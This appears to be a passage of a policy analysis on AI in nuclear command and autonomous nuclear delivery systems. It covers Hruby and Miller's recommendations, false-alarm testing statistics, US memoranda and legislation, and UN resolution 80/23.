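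A survey also can't reproduce a leader's position in a crisis. Respondents faced no consequences for a wrong answer, and most MPs would have no part in the final decision. A prime minister would have advisers and allies to consult and could try to negotiate with Moscow. The prime minister also might not know whether the automated system was real and switched on, whereas the experiment told respondents that it was. The study examined only the target of the threat, so it can't show whether a Russian leader would give up control.

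### Autonomous delivery systems

Automation can also be used after a human has ordered a launch, in the weapon or the vehicle that carries it. Hruby and Miller define a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without meaningful human control. The abilities they list for a fully autonomous nuclear system include changing course, identifying a target, loitering, avoiding obstacles or interceptors, and returning home.

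Ballistic missiles don't meet this definition. They fly without human contact after launch and may correct their course to stay on their trajectory, but people choose the target and trajectory in advance. Hruby and Miller found no fully autonomous nuclear weapon in 2021. The United States planned to give its B-21 bomber the option to fly without a crew, but only on non-nuclear missions.

The harder cases are two Russian systems that Putin announced in March 2018. Poseidon is in effect a giant nuclear-powered torpedo. Hruby and Miller did not know whether it would follow a programmed route or find its own way around obstacles. Its explosive yield seems too large to require precise aim, so they thought it probably had a preset detonation point and was semi-autonomous. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia says can stay in the air for days. It might loiter or change course,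 but Russia had not published details of its autonomous technology. A crash could spread radioactive material from both its reactor and its warhead, so its navigation would have to be exceptionally reliable and able to fail safely.

Both programmes were still in testing in the second half of 2026. In August, Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026) reported that the Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry Poseidon, was on sea trials in the White Sea. 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reports that the submarine could be delivered in one to two years and cites experts who expect the first Poseidons to be on duty before 2030. One of them, Dmitry Boltenkov, said that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean and start when it received a signal. That would be a form of loitering,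 although a person could still send the signal.

*Busting the Burevestnik* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2024) discusses satellite images of a probable Burevestnik deployment site about 300 miles north of Moscow. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) describes two Russian telemetry aircraft arriving at the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya in August, a possible sign of another test. None of this activity shows how much of either weapon's route its software controls.

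Hruby and Miller see advantages in autonomy. A weapon that could take long, indirect routes past defences would give its owner more confidence in a second strike. Better targeting might also let a state use fewer or smaller warheads. But an attacker could hack the navigation system or feed it false satellite coordinates, a method that has already diverted drones.

Hruby and Miller also object that an adversary couldn't predict what a long-range, loitering weapon would do, and might assume the worst and escalate. Better engineering could reduce the risk of hacking or malfunction, but a weapon that reliably changed course to avoid detection would still be unpredictable to an adversary.

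### How broad should a ban be?

In the executive summary, Hruby and Miller call a ban on fully autonomous systems "warranted" until the technology is better understood and proven. They are more tentative in the main text, where they write that a ban "should be considered" and that an agreement could allow some semi-autonomy as the technology matures. They do not ask for a permanent ban on all autonomy in either place.

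Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, two nuclear policy specialists, have proposed a narrower rule. According to Hruby and Miller, states would ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. Once a weapon is on its way, being able to recall or redirect it may matter most. The Chinese article gives Poseidon's believed top speed as 110 to 130 kilometres an hour, so a 6,000-kilometre journey would take about two days. A crisis could end in that time, and a working recall order would then prevent a catastrophe. But an enemy could jam or imitate the link that carried the order.

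Hruby and Miller think Cox and Williams's idea may deserve consideration later, but that a full ban is more prudent for now and "likely more verifiable". They don't explain how inspectors would verify a ban. Recall depends on software and secret communication links, which an inspector couldn't judge from the outside and a state would be reluctant to reveal. Under a full ban, inspectors wouldn't have to check whether a weapon could be recalled, but if the ban allowed semi-autonomous weapons, they would still have to distinguish those from fully autonomous ones. A Poseidon on a programmed route could look the same as one that chose its own. Hruby and Miller's list of autonomous abilities also leaves unclear whether a weapon needs all of them or only one to count as fully autonomous. A ban would be easier to verify if it covered something visible, such as every uncrewed nuclear vehicle built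 to loiter, but Russia would have to give up weapons it has spent years developing.

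## What does the paper ask governments to do, and what have they done since?

Hruby and Miller recommend research on making AI safe enough for uses where a failure would be catastrophic, public statements from nuclear-armed states on how far machines may control their weapons, and international talks. The clearest progress since 2021 has been on public statements. At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the promises differ in scope.

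### Research and testing

The first recommendation, mainly for US national security agencies, is to give priority to AI designs with low technical risk, new methods of testing and verification (TEVV), and fail-safe protocols. A fail-safe system stays in a safe state when something breaks, which for a nuclear weapon means above all that it doesn't launch. Hruby and Miller also want the agencies to include companies and universities in the work and publish the results where security allows, because they think nuclear-armed states are most likely to act responsibly if they fully understand the technology. They cite Paul Scharre's warning that militaries rushing to field AI could start a "race to the bottom" on safety.

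A simple calculation, not based on any real system, illustrates why testing is difficult. Suppose a warning system has the same small probability, *p*, of raising a false alarm each time its sensors record an event. The chance of no false alarms in *n* independent events is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is less than 5% if *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. So after *n* test events with no false alarms, engineers can say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most about 3/*n*.

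Suppose the system observes 500 events a year, or 50,000 in a century. To rule out an average of more than one false alarm a century, engineers must show that *p* is no higher than 1 in 50,000. That takes about 150,000 trials without a false alarm, or 300 years of real events. A single false alarm during testing would raise the number of trials needed to about 237,000.

A computer could simulate that many events quickly, but the calculation holds only if the trials are independent and representative of real use, which they aren't if they all rely on the same faulty simulation.

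Separate checks greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If an alarm reached leaders only when two systems with unrelated faults both raised it, each system would need a false-alarm rate of only about 1 in 224. Engineers could show that by running roughly 670 trials of each system without a false alarm. This advantage disappears if one AI model analyses both the satellite and the radar data.

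Others have since proposed risk frameworks like the one Hruby and Miller asked for. In late 2024 an article in the online magazine *War on the Rocks* suggested a numerical ceiling on the risk of accidental launch, modelled on the regulation of civil nuclear power. Reactor engineers work out which chains of failures could damage the core, estimate how likely each one is and add up the likelihoods. A ceiling would give governments a rule for rejecting a use of AI, which Hruby and Miller's ranking does not. But reactor engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves, and no comparable record exists for AI in a nuclear crisis. The 2026 FAS report also proposed a standard risk framework, which would at least let analysts compare different uses of AI on the same terms.

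A third approach relies less on numbers. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, senior director Isabelle Williams calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, through misjudgement or without authority. Reviewers can look for dangerous paths through a system even when nobody can estimate how likely they are. But Williams warns that past reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, and AI may undermine both assumptions. Reviewers would also have to examine AI outside NC3, in intelligence and cyber operations.

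The US government has ordered some of the research. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which directs national security agencies to prioritise work on AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard TEVV methods, and it asks for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. The memorandum covers national security in general and does not mention nuclear weapons. It allows publication of the test methods "where appropriate", so it is unclear how much outside researchers will see.

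In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reads the memorandum as a turn towards caution, partly because of its testing requirements. But the White House also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models available "without delay". It gives no rule for cases where thorough testing takes longer than commanders want to wait.

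Congress has pushed for testing as well. According to LawAI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 goes further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would set testing criteria for autonomous weapons and military AI and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such a record could supply some of the missing data on how these systems fail. The draft gives the testing work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

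### Public declarations

The second recommendation concerns declaratory policy, which is what a state says publicly about how it will use or control its nuclear weapons. Hruby and Miller offer three model statements:

- humans will always authorise the use of nuclear weapons
- the state will not develop fully autonomous nuclear-weapon systems
- AI decision-support tools within NC3 will always include non-nuclear responses among the options they generate.

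In 2021, Hruby and Miller found no public US statement on automated control of nuclear weapons, only a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons in general. They called it "concerning" that China had declared no policy on human supervision of AI in its nuclear forces.

Both governments later took public positions on human control of nuclear weapons, which the paper may or may not have influenced. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment that year in a joint document for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use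 nuclear weapons".

China joined the 2024 statement, but it commits to less than the 2022 texts, which cover actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. Letting software choose, unchecked, which radar tracks a president's advisers see could break the 2022 commitments, but it would be compatible with the 2024 statement as long as a person gave the order.

The US position became less clear in 2026. The White House's June memorandum rescinds Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That guidance included an October 2024 framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from the same critical nuclear actions. The public text that replaces it has no equivalent rule.

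This doesn't show that the United States has changed its policy on nuclear launch. The memorandum does not withdraw the 2022 or 2024 statements, it stresses the chain of command, and it orders a classified annex on sensitive issues that could include nuclear weapons. In June a defence official told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that Pentagon policy ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But much of the purpose of a declaration is to reassure other governments, and a rule in a classified annex can't reassure Moscow or Beijing.

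The official cited Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, whose current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that Liang says has lacked a clear definition. The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Hruby and Miller's second model statement has the same problem, because a state could promise not to build fully autonomous nuclear weapons and then define the term so narrowly that none of its weapons qualified.

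AI suppliers are unlikely to provide a substitute for government policy. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", as Klare recounts. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system their personnel depend on.

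Legislation would be harder to reverse than a memorandum. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action. The Senate committee's 2027 draft would turn that principle into a specific prohibition. According to Liang, it would bar AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a rule that members of both parties first proposed in 2023. Because the ban covers detonation as well as launch, it would apply to a torpedo that a person launched but an autonomous system detonated.

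The ban's prospects were uncertain in the autumn. The House committee's version directs the Pentagon to update its directive but is less specific about what to put in it. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records a vote of 50 to 46 on 14 July to take up the Senate bill, short of the 60 votes needed. In mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had still been approved only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

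Hruby and Miller's third model statement has had the least success, since none of these declarations or proposals requires decision aids to offer non-nuclear options. Governments could easily make this promise and keep it without much effect. For example, a tool could list a diplomatic response last, with a poor predicted outcome, and still comply.

### International talks and resolution 80/23

Hruby and Miller's third recommendation is that military officers and outside experts discuss AI in talks on strategic stability. They repeat a suggestion by Jessica Cox and Heather Williams that the five states the NPT recognises as nuclear-armed (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) put emerging technology on the agenda of their annual meetings. They also propose working on common technical standards for testing and, eventually, agreeing on limits.

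Cooperation might begin with less sensitive uses of AI, such as guarding nuclear materials or detecting the spread of nuclear weapons. In a 2021 study, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies found that AI could search public trade data for unknown companies that might be involved in proliferation. States could work together on such a tool without revealing much about their own arsenals.

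On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly took the broadest diplomatic step so far by adopting resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight of all NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily to international forums on how they implement those policies. It also asks states to develop confidence-building measures. The resolution is not legally binding.

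In the General Assembly, 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Some reports give 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, which was the result of an earlier vote in the First Committee, which handles disarmament (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

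Six of the nine countries that voted against the resolution have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The UN's account lists only the votes against, so China, India and Pakistan must each have supported the resolution, abstained or not voted.

The British and French votes are the most surprising, because the UN General Assembly quotes the two countries' own commitment to human control in the resolution's preamble. Neither country opposed or abstained on a broader resolution about military AI that the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5, so they may have objected to something specific in the nuclear text. One possibility is its scope, since requiring human control over entire NC3 systems goes further than their commitment, which covers critical actions. Another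 is its opening claim that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the "only absolute guarantee" against their use, which conflicts with a policy of deterrence.

The United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, did explain its vote against the broader resolution. Klare quotes the US delegation's warning about "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI. That reasoning could also apply to resolution 80/23, but the delegation gave it for the broader one. The vote against 80/23 is not in itself evidence that the United States wants to automate nuclear launch, since it had agreed with China a year earlier to keep the decision in human hands.

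The Assembly also adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in general, which encourages work towards a future agreement. The United Nations records 164 votes for, six against and seven abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. An agreement on fully autonomous nuclear weapons would need the support of several of these states. In resolution 80/23, the Assembly put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

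### Limits that are hard to verify

In 2025 Herbert Lin, a specialist in technology and security at Stanford University, pointed out that limits on AI in nuclear systems are hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and measure silos, but two command centres can look identical while running different software. A state could show inspectors one program and install another after they left. Any weakness the inspectors found would also be useful to an attacker.

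Some limits are worthwhile even if nobody can verify them. A state that keeps a human in control lowers its own risk of starting a nuclear war by accident, whatever its rivals do. This argument is weaker for a state that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike, and an unverified promise from its rivals won't change its mind.

Confidence-building measures can help even if they don't prove compliance. States could explain which officials must approve a launch, compare methods for testing AI, or report serious malfunctions to each other. A government could lie about any of these, but it would have to keep the lie consistent with its training, exercises and published doctrine. Regular contact would also give officers someone to call when a warning system behaved strangely.

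States are much less likely to restrain themselves when it comes to new sensors. Hruby and Miller found that AI able to spot mobile missiles before launch could be destabilising, yet none of their three model statements covers such AI. A state could adopt all three, keep a human in charge of every launch and still build a satellite network that made its rivals fear a first strike. The network's owner gains an advantage while its rivals bear most of the immediate danger, so it has little selfish reason to hold back.

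The closest US proposal is a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026 to ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. Liang reports that the Senate committee left the ban out of its defence bill. Even if the ban became law, it might not stop the military from using AI to find mobile missiles for conventional strikes or early warning. Rivals could count the satellites in orbit but couldn't tell which of those purposes the software served.
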